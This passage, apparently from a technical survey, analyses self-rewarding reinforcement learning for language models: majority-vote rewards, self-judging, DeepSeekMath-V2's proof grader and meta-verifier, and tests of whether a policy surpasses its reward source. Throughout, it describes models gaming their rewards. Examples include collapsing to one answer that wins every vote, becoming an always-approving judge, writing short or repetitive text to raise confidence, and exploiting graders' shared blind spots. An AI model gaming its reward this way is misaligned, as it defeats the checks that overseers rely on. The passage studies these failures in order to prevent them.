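URPO trains the model with GRPO throughout, but adds open-ended requests only after 100 steps, once the model has had some practice at judging. Qwen2.5-7B trained with URPO scored 44.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 42.2 when trained with a separate reward model and 41.6 before this training. It averaged 35.7 on maths tests, up from 32.7 with the separate reward model.

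Lu and colleagues then removed the preference data. On RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgements, the resulting model scored only 62.4, compared with 57.2 for the untrained model and about 85 for models trained on mixtures that included preference data. Lu and colleagues concluded that a base model's own rewards are not enough to make it a reliable judge. They did not report how well the model trained without preference data wrote, so the experiment does not show how much its weaker judging affected its responses.

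The paper's headline RewardBench score, 85.15, beats the separate reward model's 83.55, but it comes from a version trained without open-ended requests, which therefore never rewarded its own responses. The score is good evidence that solving maths problems makes a model a better judge. A version that rewarded its own responses but trained without maths or coding problems scored 84.70.

### The gap that drives self-improvement

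A model can learn from its own judgements only if it judges answers better than it produces them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, expect self-training to be useful as long as this *generation–verification gap* stays positive. Let $J(\pi)$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, and let $\pi_v$ be the distribution that remains after the model discards the answers it judges to be wrong. The gap is then

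$$\text{gap} = J(\pi_v) - J(\pi)$$

Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time. As a judge, it approves 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Approved correct answers make up 32% of all its answers and approved wrong answers make up 18%, so 64% of the approved answers are correct. The gap between this share and the model's original accuracy is 24 percentage points. If the model approved everything, the share would be 40% and the gap would be zero. If it approved wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones, the gap would be negative and training would make the model worse.

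Self-improvement depends on the gap, because training on approved answers moves the policy from $\pi$ towards $\pi_v$. Whether the gap closes depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If they are random, the model can judge its new answers with the same error rates, and a second round raises accuracy from 64% to 83%. If the judge always approves the same wrong answers, the policy writes only approved answers after one round, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 64%. A model that judges its own work is probably closer to this second case, because the misconception that led it to a wrong answer also makes the answer look right.

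### A majority vote for the wrong answer

Many methods skip the judging step and use the majority-vote reward from the first section, which is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time, the same wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other answers the remaining 15%.

With enough samples, the wrong answer wins the vote. If it has probability $p$ before training, the odds formula from the first section gives its probability under the best policy:

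$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

With a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.5, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 7.39, and $p^*$ is 3.33/3.88, or 86%. A second round that starts from this policy goes further:

| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer with the most votes | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| Right answer | 40% | 10% | 2% |
| Other answers | 15% | 4% | under 1% |
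| Average reward | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The reward nearly doubles in the first round while accuracy falls by three-quarters. If the two leading answers had swapped places, the same calculation would have made the model right 86% of the time, and the reward does not indicate which case applies.

Researchers call this *sharpening*. Without an outside signal, training concentrates the policy on the answers it already gives most often. But when the vote is close, chance can change the result. In a sample of 32 answers to this problem, the right answer would get the most votes about a third of the time, and a few early wins could make it the most common answer.

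Majority votes often help because wrong answers tend to vary more than right ones. If the model gave the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% each, a vote over many samples would almost always pick the right one.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward based on a majority vote among 32 answers to each problem. On three held-out mathematics competitions, the model at its best was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the three training sets, it essentially matched a model trained on correct answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest set, it kept pace at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps, and then got much worse, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

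After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned the maximum reward because a policy that always gives the same answer wins every vote.

Sharpening alone doesn't predict a collapse. If the model settled on the answer it initially favoured for each problem, its final accuracy would equal that of a majority vote by the untrained model. A majority vote is usually more accurate than a single answer, so accuracy would rise and level off. A collapse means the favoured answers changed. The network uses the same weights for every problem, and learning to give the same answer to all of them can be easier than learning to solve them.

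One of Shafayat and colleagues' remedies supports this explanation. They stored the untrained model's majority votes as labels and trained on those, instead of updating the votes as the policy changed. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as with updated votes. In this case, a reward that changed with the policy brought no clear benefit and made collapse possible. Internal Coherence Maximization avoids the same danger by finalizing its labels before training begins.

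Two other remedies worked. Holding back 1% of DAPO as a labelled test set was enough to show when to stop training. Training only on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and after three passes the model performed about as well as one trained on the whole set with correct answers. The researchers could pick out the easy problems without labels by choosing those on which the untrained model's answers agreed most.

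He et al. found the same rise and fall with majority votes and with four rewards for confidence. They tuned the settings for each reward separately, and nearly every setting eventually failed. The most stable setting they found lasted only about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

The methods failed in different ways. Majority voting degraded slowly, as did a reward for making word predictions that were far from uniform. When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the model learned to write very little. If a model gives each word a probability of 0.9, a ten-word response has a probability of 0.35, while a hundred-word response has a probability of 0.00003. Rewards that average confidence over the words avoid this bias toward short responses, but the model learned to repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

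### Tasks that are easy to check

Self-judging has worked better when checking an answer takes much less skill than finding it. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 45 from 3, 7 and 8 may take a few attempts, but checking that (7 + 8) × 3 = 45 takes only simple arithmetic.

He et al. trained two small models on 4,000 Countdown problems. Each model wrote a solution and then, given a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. The paper calls this reward external because arithmetic determines whether a solution is correct. But the model itself did the checking, so the reward could still become inaccurate as the model changed.

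After about 200 steps, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as the policy found solutions that the judge wrongly approved. The verdicts' accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout. Both models ended up performing much better than versions trained with a reward for confidence.

The judge also had to be able to follow its instructions. A 1.7-billion-parameter model without instruction training succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. The instruction-trained version succeeded with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%. He et al. cite DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes mathematical proofs, as another example of self-verification.

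The Countdown experiment shows that a self-judged reward can remain useful despite being exploited if the model is good enough at checking. But a calculator could have judged every solution, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can replace people where no mechanical check exists.

### How far behind true labels?

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured what a model loses by using its own verdicts instead of correct labels. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which from their statements, and adding people makes the puzzles harder.

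The model judged each of its solutions several times, and the researchers kept only solutions on which enough verdicts agreed. The model then trained with DPO on pairs of approved and rejected solutions. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with two to eight people:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One round, own verdicts | 40.7% |
| One round, true labels | 46.6% |
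| Three rounds, own verdicts | 44.1% |
| Easy puzzles then harder ones, own verdicts | 44.8% |
| Easy puzzles then harder ones, true labels | 53.3% |
| Two rounds with own verdicts, then one with true labels | 52.6% |

In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training with true labels beat self-training by 5.9 percentage points after one stage and 8.5 after two. They report a gap of 8 to 13 points, but the upper figure compares one stage of self-training with two stages that used true labels. True labels kept adding information after the model's own verdicts had mostly stopped improving it. After two rounds of self-training, a round with true labels added more than 8 points, while a third round of self-training added less than one.

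Self-training made the model more likely to solve a puzzle on its first attempt but hardly changed how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. The model more often gave solutions it could already find, and it found few new ones, as sharpening predicts.

With a larger model, self-judging came much closer to matching training on true labels. Gemma 3 12B wrote a solution, criticised it, and revised it, then trained on cases where it judged that the revision had fixed a mistake. Accuracy rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% for one round of training on true labels without revisions. The 0.8-point gap is within the noise. The same method did not improve a 1-billion-parameter model, which often tried to correct solutions that were already right.

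The results on ordinary maths problems were less impressive. Qi and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on 20,000 prompts, including proofs and science questions without checkable answers. The model's score on a standard set of maths problems rose from 75.8% to 77.4%. They suspect that the model couldn't reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible one, but they couldn't test this because they had no correct labels for those prompts.

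### When the judge approves everything

A model that judges itself can raise its reward without writing anything better, by becoming a more generous judge. Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$, and $\rho_\theta(y)$ the probability that it approves of it. Both depend on the same weights $\theta$, so the gradient of the average reward has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\rho_\theta(y) = \underbrace{\sum_y \rho_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)}_{\text{write approved responses more often}} + \underbrace{\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \rho_\theta(y)}_{\text{approve existing responses more often}}$$

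With a separate judge, the policy's training cannot change $\rho$, so it can only change the writing. Yuan and colleagues' method also has some protection, because it trains on comparisons between responses and discards ties, so a judge that gives every response full marks produces no training data.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow detailed instructions, such as length limits and words to avoid, and scored its responses against checklists. When the model judged its own responses and its approval served as the reward, its accuracy on IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a model follows such instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. They call this failure *always-yes collapse*.

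Besides the shared weights, they blame shared habits. The mistakes a model makes most easily as a writer are often the ones it overlooks as a judge. They added three safeguards:

- The model also trains as a judge on labelled examples, so that its idea of a satisfied requirement doesn't depend only on its own output.
- It trains on its recent responses too, but only where repeated verdicts mostly agree.
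- If a response fails the checklist overall, a penalty lowers the model's tendency to approve the doubtful items.

With all three, and eight verdicts on each item, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps. This is a real improvement, but the collapse was measured over 400 steps, so the experiment doesn't show that the fix lasts. Some of the gain may come from the labelled examples. When Dash and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, 200 steps of training produced no improvement. A separate judge with 20 billion parameters raised the score to 82.4% in the same number of steps.

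Rewarding a model only for avoiding faults causes the opposite problem. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained AI agents with penalties for breaking rules, such as acting before checking that it was safe. Fixed rules detected the violations, so the judging was reliable. But with penalties alone, the agents stopped completing tasks, because doing nothing breaks no rules. Adding a reward for success solved this. Even a critic that finds every fault can therefore be a poor source of reward if it cannot recognise good work.

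### A guarantee of confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical defence of self-rewarding by proving that repeated self-training can overcome a poor start. How poor the start is is measured by $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's favourite response. If that probability is 0.5 on half of all prompts and 0.1 on the rest, $\kappa_0$ is (2 + 10)/2 = 6.

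After $T$ rounds with $n$ samples each, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{cn}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,(1+\sqrt{cn})^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any favourite response has during training, and $\gamma$ measures the smallest lead a favourite has over the runner-up. Only the last term depends on the starting model. With 10,000 samples and $c$ at 0.05, each extra round divides that term by almost 5. But a single round can fail badly if the starting model has low confidence.

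But under the theorem, a round of training succeeds if the model becomes confident, whether or not it is right. The reward in the proof is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own response. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the odds formula then cubes the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers in every round. The earlier model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong one 45%. If the other 15% is spread over many rare answers, these almost vanish after one round, and the right answer rises slightly to 41%. It then falls to 26% after two rounds and 4% after three, while the wrong answer reaches 96%.

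Fu and colleagues say their result explains why methods like Yuan and colleagues' loop succeed. But that loop uses a different reward, in which the model reads a response and scores it against written criteria. A model can give a low score to a response it was likely to write, a case the proof doesn't cover. The proof explains why self-training can be stable, but not why it should make a model more accurate.

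### Where sharpening is enough

Sharpening is useful when a model knows the right answer but gives it inconsistently. Suppose a single answer is right half the time, but the most common of 32 answers is right 70% of the time. Training on majority votes could bring the accuracy of single answers close to 70%, so users would no longer have to generate 32 answers to each question.

Letting a model judge its own answers is also fairly safe on small sets of problems. In experiments by He and colleagues, the model never collapsed during 600 steps of training on 128 problems or fewer, but it did with 512 or more. A model can therefore practise on the problems it has to solve without being given the answers. Shafayat and colleagues tried this and got modest improvements over a majority vote from the untrained model. They think training stabilises because the model soon agrees with itself on every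 problem and has nothing more to learn.

The gains do not depend on learning the right answers to the practice problems. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority vote was almost always wrong. Training made the model more confident in those wrong answers, yet its scores on two other sets of competition problems improved. Greater confidence apparently helped on problems where its most common answer was already right.

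Other methods try to make the vote more reliable. Co-Reward, which He and colleagues describe in their survey of these methods, also asks the model a reworded version of each question. An answer earns one reward for matching the majority answer to the original question and another for matching the majority answer to the reworded one. This helps against mistakes that depend on the phrasing, but if a misconception leads to the same wrong majority answer on both versions, that answer still earns both rewards.

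How long a model trains before collapsing could help developers choose a starting model. He and colleagues trained seven models on majority votes and found that those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. He and colleagues describe it as label-free, but detecting collapse requires the correct answers, because they define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%.

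## How did a proof writer and a proof grader improve each other?

A majority vote can't score a proof written in ordinary language, because every attempt to prove a theorem ends with the same conclusion, whether or not the argument works. A grader has to check whether each step holds. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model both to write such proofs and to grade them. They kept improving the grading as the proofs became harder to judge.

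Shao and colleagues had noticed that models trained only to reach correct final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then approved them. Such models have almost no generation–verification gap to learn from, so they set out to create one by training the proof grader first.

### Grading the grader

The researchers collected 17,503 problems that ask for a proof, mostly from mathematical olympiads and similar contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them several times. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0.

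The grader learned from these scores by reinforcement learning. It read a problem and a proof, without a reference solution, then listed any flaws and gave a score. If the response followed the required format, the reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ was the experts' score and $s'$ was the grader's.

A grader can earn this reward in full without finding the real error. Suppose a proof divides by a number that could be zero, and the experts score the proof 0. A grader that misses this mistake, objects to a correct step instead and also gives the proof 0 earns the full reward because its score is right. Anyone who used its criticism to revise the proof would change the wrong step.

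Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a *meta-verifier*, a model that grades the grader's analysis. Experts rated a set of analyses on whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. The grader's reward then became

$$R_{\text{grader}} = (1-|s'-s|)\times m$$

where $m$ is the meta-verifier's rating of 0, 0.5 or 1. A grader that invents the only flaw it reports now earns nothing, even if its score is right. On proofs held out from training, the average rating of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and these ratings, so the 0.96 may partly reflect analyses that suit the meta-verifier.

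Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent test in *AdvancedMathBench*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter grader on university-level proofs annotated by experts and tested it on 94 others. When they rewarded only correct verdicts, the grader caught 67.3% of the invalid proofs. When they also rewarded explanations that matched the experts', it caught 72.1% and accepted about as many valid proofs as before. Checking a grader's reasons can therefore improve its verdicts too, at least when an expert's analysis is available for comparison.

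DeepSeek's meta-verifier does not penalise the grader for missing a flaw, because it is instructed to treat a report of no flaws as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the comparison with the label $s$ penalises a missed flaw, so the grader's ability to find flaws depends on the quality of the labels.

### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

In each round of training, Shao and colleagues improved the grader first. The proof writer then started from the grader's weights and trained on the contest problems, with the grader scoring its proofs.

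The writer still overrated its own work. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made part of the reward depend on the self-assessment. If the grader gives the proof $s$ and the writer gives itself $s'$, the reward is

$$R_{\text{writer}} = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\times m$$

where $m$ is now the rating of the writer's self-assessment. These are the rewards when $m$ is 1:

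| Proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Finds no flaws | 1.00 |
| Small gap | Reports the gap | 0.62 |
| Small gap | Claims to be correct | 0.50 |
| Fatal error | Reports the error | 0.24 |
| Fatal error | Claims to be correct | 0.00 |

The writer always earns some reward for assessing its proof honestly, but it earns much more for a correct proof than for an honestly reported failure. It therefore earns the most by looking for flaws and fixing them before it finishes. It also can't raise its reward by grading itself more generously, as in the always-yes collapse, because the separate grader determines $s$.

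From the second round on, each new grader started from a model that combined the previous round's writing and grading skills. Practice at writing proofs may help with grading them. When Kong and colleagues compared eleven models on the same exam problems, the better proof writers usually caught more invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78). They were not much better graders overall (0.21), because some of them also rejected many valid proofs.

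### Labels from repeated reading

As the writer improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. Shao and colleagues first helped the experts by showing them flaws that the grader had reported. They then realised that the experts were mostly confirming or dismissing reports, which the meta-verifier could already do, and they automated the whole process:

1. The grader reads each new proof many times, independently.
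2. When a reading reports flaws, the meta-verifier checks the report several times. The report counts only if a majority of the checks confirm it.
3. The system finds the lowest score that any reading gave. If enough confirmed readings gave that score, it becomes the label.
4. If no reading produces a confirmed flaw, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

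This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give a figure for the agreement.

A hypothetical example shows why the procedure needs both repeated reading and confirmation. Suppose a grader has a 30% chance of catching a real flaw each time it reads a flawed proof. It would miss 70% of flawed proofs after one reading, 5.8% ($0.7^8$) after eight, and about one in eight billion after 64. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of reporting a flaw in a correct proof, 64 readings would produce at least one false report for 96% of correct proofs.

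Checking each reported flaw removes most of these false alarms. If each check by the meta-verifier is right 80% of the time, a majority of five checks wrongly confirms an invented flaw 5.8% of the time. The share of correct proofs with at least one false alarm then falls from 96% to 17%, and the share with at least two falls to 1.5%. A real flaw would still produce about 18 confirmed reports in 64 readings, so a rule that requires two confirmed reports would almost never miss it.

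The grader then trains on the labels, so it can learn to catch in one reading a flaw that it previously caught in only a few of 64. Retraining a reward model on fresh labels from the same people keeps it up to date, but this grader can also become more competent, because the labels are better than the judgement of the grader that helped to produce them. DeepSeek uses computation instead of experts' time to get this improvement.

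### Where more reading stops helping

The calculation assumes that every flaw is visible to the grader and that each reading is a fresh chance to notice it. Suppose instead that 5% of flawed proofs contain a kind of flaw that the grader never sees:

| Readings | Flawed proofs missed if all flaws are visible | Flawed proofs missed if 5% are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 10.5% |
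| 16 | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| 64 | almost none | 5.0% |

After about 16 readings, nearly all the remaining misses are invisible flaws.

Real graders have large blind spots of this kind. Kong and colleagues' improved grader caught 77% of invalid proofs in a single reading. If its misses had been independent, it would have missed fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000 across all eight readings. When they accepted a proof only if all eight readings approved it, the grader still missed 15% of invalid proofs.

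Readings by a different model can help more. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) had three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra read 300 proofs eight times each. They treated a proof as correct if a jury of three other companies' models gave it full marks. Requiring a proof to pass all eight readings by the strictest version let through 4.5% of the wrong proofs. Adding eight readings by a version with different training cut this to 1.1%, while adding eight by the original, more lenient version cut it only to 3.4%.

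The stricter pair also rejected 81% of the correct proofs. This is tolerable in a search, where the writer can keep revising, but a training reward that used the same rule would give no credit for most correct proofs. One wrong proof received full marks in all 24 readings, although an explicit counterexample refutes its answer.

Even models from different companies can miss the same flaws. Moshkov and colleagues entered their system in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where its own graders estimated its score at about 32 points out of 42, and the outside jury later estimated about the same. The official graders gave it 30, which was enough for a gold medal. On two problems, both sets of models had given credit for proofs that earned only one point each from the official graders, which Moshkov and colleagues call a "shared blind spot".

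Training can make a grader's blind spots more important. Suppose a writer produces 1,000 proofs, of which 380 have flaws the grader can detect and 20 have flaws it misses. If training removes nine-tenths of the detectable flaws, 38 remain alongside the same 20, so the share of flawed proofs that the grader misses rises from 5% to about a third. Automatic labelling makes this worse because it gives the label 1 to any proof with no confirmed flaw. The next grader then learns to approve the missed flaws, and the writer receives full reward for repeating them.

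Correcting such errors takes information from outside the readings, which could come from experts or from a formal proof checker such as Lean. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. On four of five benchmarks, graders trained on these labels beat graders trained on a large set of human labels. The study did not try a model's labels on the same proofs, so part of the gain may come from the choice of proofs. Its examples of errors also came from one model's mistakes, which may cover too narrow a range.

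### Who graded the results?

DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results were among the best of 2025, although AI systems have since proved much harder theorems. The strength of the evidence depends on who did the grading:

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Solved five of six problems | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Solved four of six, with part marks on another | Experts |
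| Putnam 2024 | 118 points out of 120 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench (60 problems) | Beat Google DeepMind's gold-medal model on the easier half and came close on the harder half | DeepSeek's experts |
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese national contest | Beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Its own grader |
| IMO Shortlist 2024 (31 problems) | Proofs improved with repeated revision | Its own grader |

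The highest human score on that Putnam was 90. For all three contests, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, graded each proof 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 gradings. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed every grading, so the grader's strictest standard matched the experts' judgment on those problems.

The results in the last two rows are weaker evidence because the writer had trained to satisfy the grader that scored it, while GPT-5 and Gemini had not. Shao and colleagues also didn't train a writer against a grader frozen after the first round, so their results show that the whole system works, but not how much of its success came from updating the grader.

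### What people supplied

Experts labelled both proofs and the grader's analyses, and later checked the automatic labels. Nearly everything the grader learned about what counts as a flaw therefore goes back to the experts' judgements or to what the model already knew.

People also wrote the grading standard, and they had to choose how strict to make it because mathematics doesn't determine that. Under their standard, a proof that relies on a result from a published paper can't earn full marks unless it proves that result too. This makes sense for a contest, but working mathematicians cite papers all the time. Kong and colleagues examined the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 had rejected and attributed 94 of the rejections to excessive strictness, often about omissions that mathematicians normally accept.

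People also supplied the problems. The loop improved the proofs and the grading but did not produce harder problems, so developers still have to choose problems of suitable difficulty. Moshkov and colleagues selected 9,597 problems that their model solved in one to three of four attempts.

### Later systems and other subjects

DeepSeek reused the dataset and reward method to train an experimental model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) then trained a much smaller Nvidia model, with 30 billion parameters, partly on Speciale's examples of writing and checking proofs. The smaller model scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO 2025 problems. A former gold medallist on the team graded five of the solutions. A language model with a reference solution graded the sixth, because its long calculations would have been hard for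 a person to check.

Moshkov and colleagues also reused the proof writer's reward but left out the self-assessment term. Their model's proofs still improved quickly in training, as judged by GPT-5.5, so the term isn't essential, though they did not measure what it would have added. Yang and colleagues copied the skills from a finished model, and Moshkov and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for the writing, so neither Nvidia project replicated the full loop.

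DeepSeek has since extended the design beyond mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using the policy itself as the judge on tasks that are hard to verify. The policy scores responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its writing. The paper reports robust scoring and better performance with only a small number of human annotations, but it describes the method only briefly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that companies often document such methods only partially.

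It is less clear how automatic labelling would work on these tasks. A meta-verifier can confirm that a proof divides by zero, because the division is visible and everyone agrees it is an error. If the model calls a short story's ending predictable in one reading and satisfying in another, a majority vote shows which opinion it gives more often, but there may be no error to confirm.

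## What evidence would show that a model has passed its reward source?

DeepSeek's researchers could tell that their proof writer had improved because experts could still mark its proofs. If the proofs had been too hard for every available expert, nobody could have confirmed that they were better, or that the updated grader marked them more accurately than the old one. A rising score would not have been enough evidence, because the score would also rise if the writer and the grader had both changed in ways that made worthless proofs score well.

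Researchers avoid this problem by testing on tasks whose correct answers are known but not used in training. They also have to specify what the policy is supposed to have surpassed. Suppose a judge model answers 50% of a set of questions correctly, but picks the correct answer 70% of the time when shown eight answers that include it. A policy trained on the judge's scores that reaches 65% is better than the judge at answering, which is unsurprising if checking answers is easier than producing them. A policy that reaches 80% has learned something it could not have learned from the judge's choices on those questions. According to the competence argument, this will not happen, so refuting the argument requires such a result.

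### A loop that drifts

Suppose a policy answers questions about home repairs. Its short, plain answers are correct 80% of the time, but its long, confident ones are correct only 50% of the time because each extra claim could be wrong. At first, the policy gives long answers 30% of the time, and the reward model scores them only 0.2 higher than short ones.

After each round of training, the researchers pair new responses with old ones, label the new ones "better" and fit a new reward model to the labels. (Shi and colleagues also assumed that newer responses are better, but with safeguards that this example leaves out.) The policy now writes long responses more often, so when a pair contains one long and one short response, the long one is more likely to be new. The reward model therefore learns a stronger preference for length, which the policy follows in the next round.

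If the preference is $g$, the odds formula from the first section multiplies the policy's odds of writing a long answer by $e^{g/\beta}$. Those are also the odds that the long answer in a mixed pair is the new one. A standard reward model sets the gap between its scores to the logarithm of those odds, which is $g/\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the preference doubles every round:

| Round | Reward model's preference for length | Long, confident answers | Average reward (short answer = 0) | Correct answers |
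|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 30% | 0.06 | 71% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 39% | 0.08 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 59% | 0.23 | 62% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 88% | 0.70 | 54% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 99% | 1.59 | 50% |

Testing the reward model on its own labels would not expose the problem. A reward model that prefers longer answers matches 60% of the labels on mixed pairs after the first round and 96% after the fourth, so it appears to be getting more accurate. The decline shows only in the last column, which has to come from someone outside the loop, such as a plumber who checks the answers.

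Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the policy's skill, the accuracy of its feedback and the quality of its practice tasks separately. In the home-repair loop, skill and feedback accuracy both get worse, but they don't always change together. The conventional reward model in the RACE experiments did well on a standard test of preference judgements but produced the weakest policy. Task quality matters too, since a policy's success rate can rise just because the system has started giving it easier problems.

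Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Zhong shows in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (2026) how far such a loop can drift. A 2-billion-parameter model answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. Zhong ran this 60 times, with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. Some runs produced a model that claimed human feelings, while others produced one that spoke as a Party loyalist or wrote strings of hyphenated words. One model had learned to say that its answer deserved "a full Band 10/10".

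Zhong calls this a toy project, and most of the questions had no right answer for the model to drift away from. But it does suggest an easy check, repeating a training run with different random seeds. If the results differ widely, the runs can't all have been approaching the same standard. Agreement proves less, since every run of the home-repair loop would end with long, confident answers.

### Four ways to test the claim

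Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the truth. This design lets researchers score thousands of responses at every stage of training, so it suits questions about drift, such as whether updating the reward delays the point at which quality peaks. It can show that a policy has passed its reward source only if the source is weaker than the gold model and the gold model stays out of training. Wolf and colleagues' gold model labelled fresh responses in every round, so their policies could approach its standard, but the experiment could not show that they had exceeded it.

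Burns and colleagues' weak-teacher design is a more direct test because it scores the teacher and the student against the same withheld labels. If the student clearly beats the teacher, it has passed its source on that task, but the test only covers tasks that people can already do.

Researchers also have to avoid using the labels to make decisions, such as which version of a method to report. Suppose they test 100 versions on 500 questions, every version has a true accuracy of 60%, and luck affects each score independently. The best score will be about 65%. The AI agents' record score in the search for weak-to-strong methods has this weakness.

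A third option is to check the policy's answers later, either with a proof checker or against what happens in the world. For example, a policy could train on a judge's opinion of its forecasts, and researchers could score the forecasts a year later. Of these designs, only this one can show that a policy does better than everyone alive, because nobody needs to know the answers when training ends. The experiment on guessing bloggers' gender came close to this design.

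But outcomes arrive slowly and depend a lot on luck. If experts are right about 60% of yes-or-no forecasts and a model is right about 65%, researchers would need nearly 1,500 forecasts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many is feasible for weather or elections, but not for tram lines. Many outcomes also don't show which part of a plan was good.

For essays, research reports and other work without a checkable answer, researchers mostly have to rely on judgments from experts who don't know which training method produced each response. These judgments can show that a policy has passed a weaker source, such as a small judge model or a group of non-specialists, but not that it has passed the experts themselves. Researchers can raise the standard somewhat by giving the experts what the reward source lacked, such as a reference solution, laboratory equipment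 or a week to read. Experts who have only ten minutes to assess a persuasive response may judge it less accurately than the source would, as Wen and colleagues' hurried graders showed.

### What a convincing result has to include

Whichever design researchers choose, a claim that a changing reward has taken a policy past its source needs at least three things.

1. *Results from a grader that took no part in training.* The EvoRubrics experiments lacked this, because DeepSeek-V3.2 graded both the training and the final tests.
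2. *A fixed-reward control with equal data and computation.* A changing reward usually arrives with new labels, extra calls to a strong model or more training, and any of these could explain an improvement. In the home-repair example, four rounds with the original reward model would have left the policy at 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for the changing one. Without that control, nobody could tell how much of the damage came from retraining. Tian and colleagues' paired copies of one policy are the cleanest control of this kind so far.
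3. *The source's own score on the same task.* This should cover both how well the source does the work and how well it picks good work from a set of responses. If the source is a panel of people or a large model, a policy can improve enormously and still be well below it.

The last item is the easiest to forget, because it doesn't affect whether a method is useful. A company that wants a small model to write better reports has good reason to be pleased if the model catches up with a large one, but that result doesn't show whether the reward source limits what the small model can learn.

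### When the outside grader is another language model

Experts are expensive, so researchers often use a second language model as the independent grader, as Shi and colleagues did with GPT-4. Such a grader is independent only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the judge used in training.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree a lot just by both being right. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

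$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

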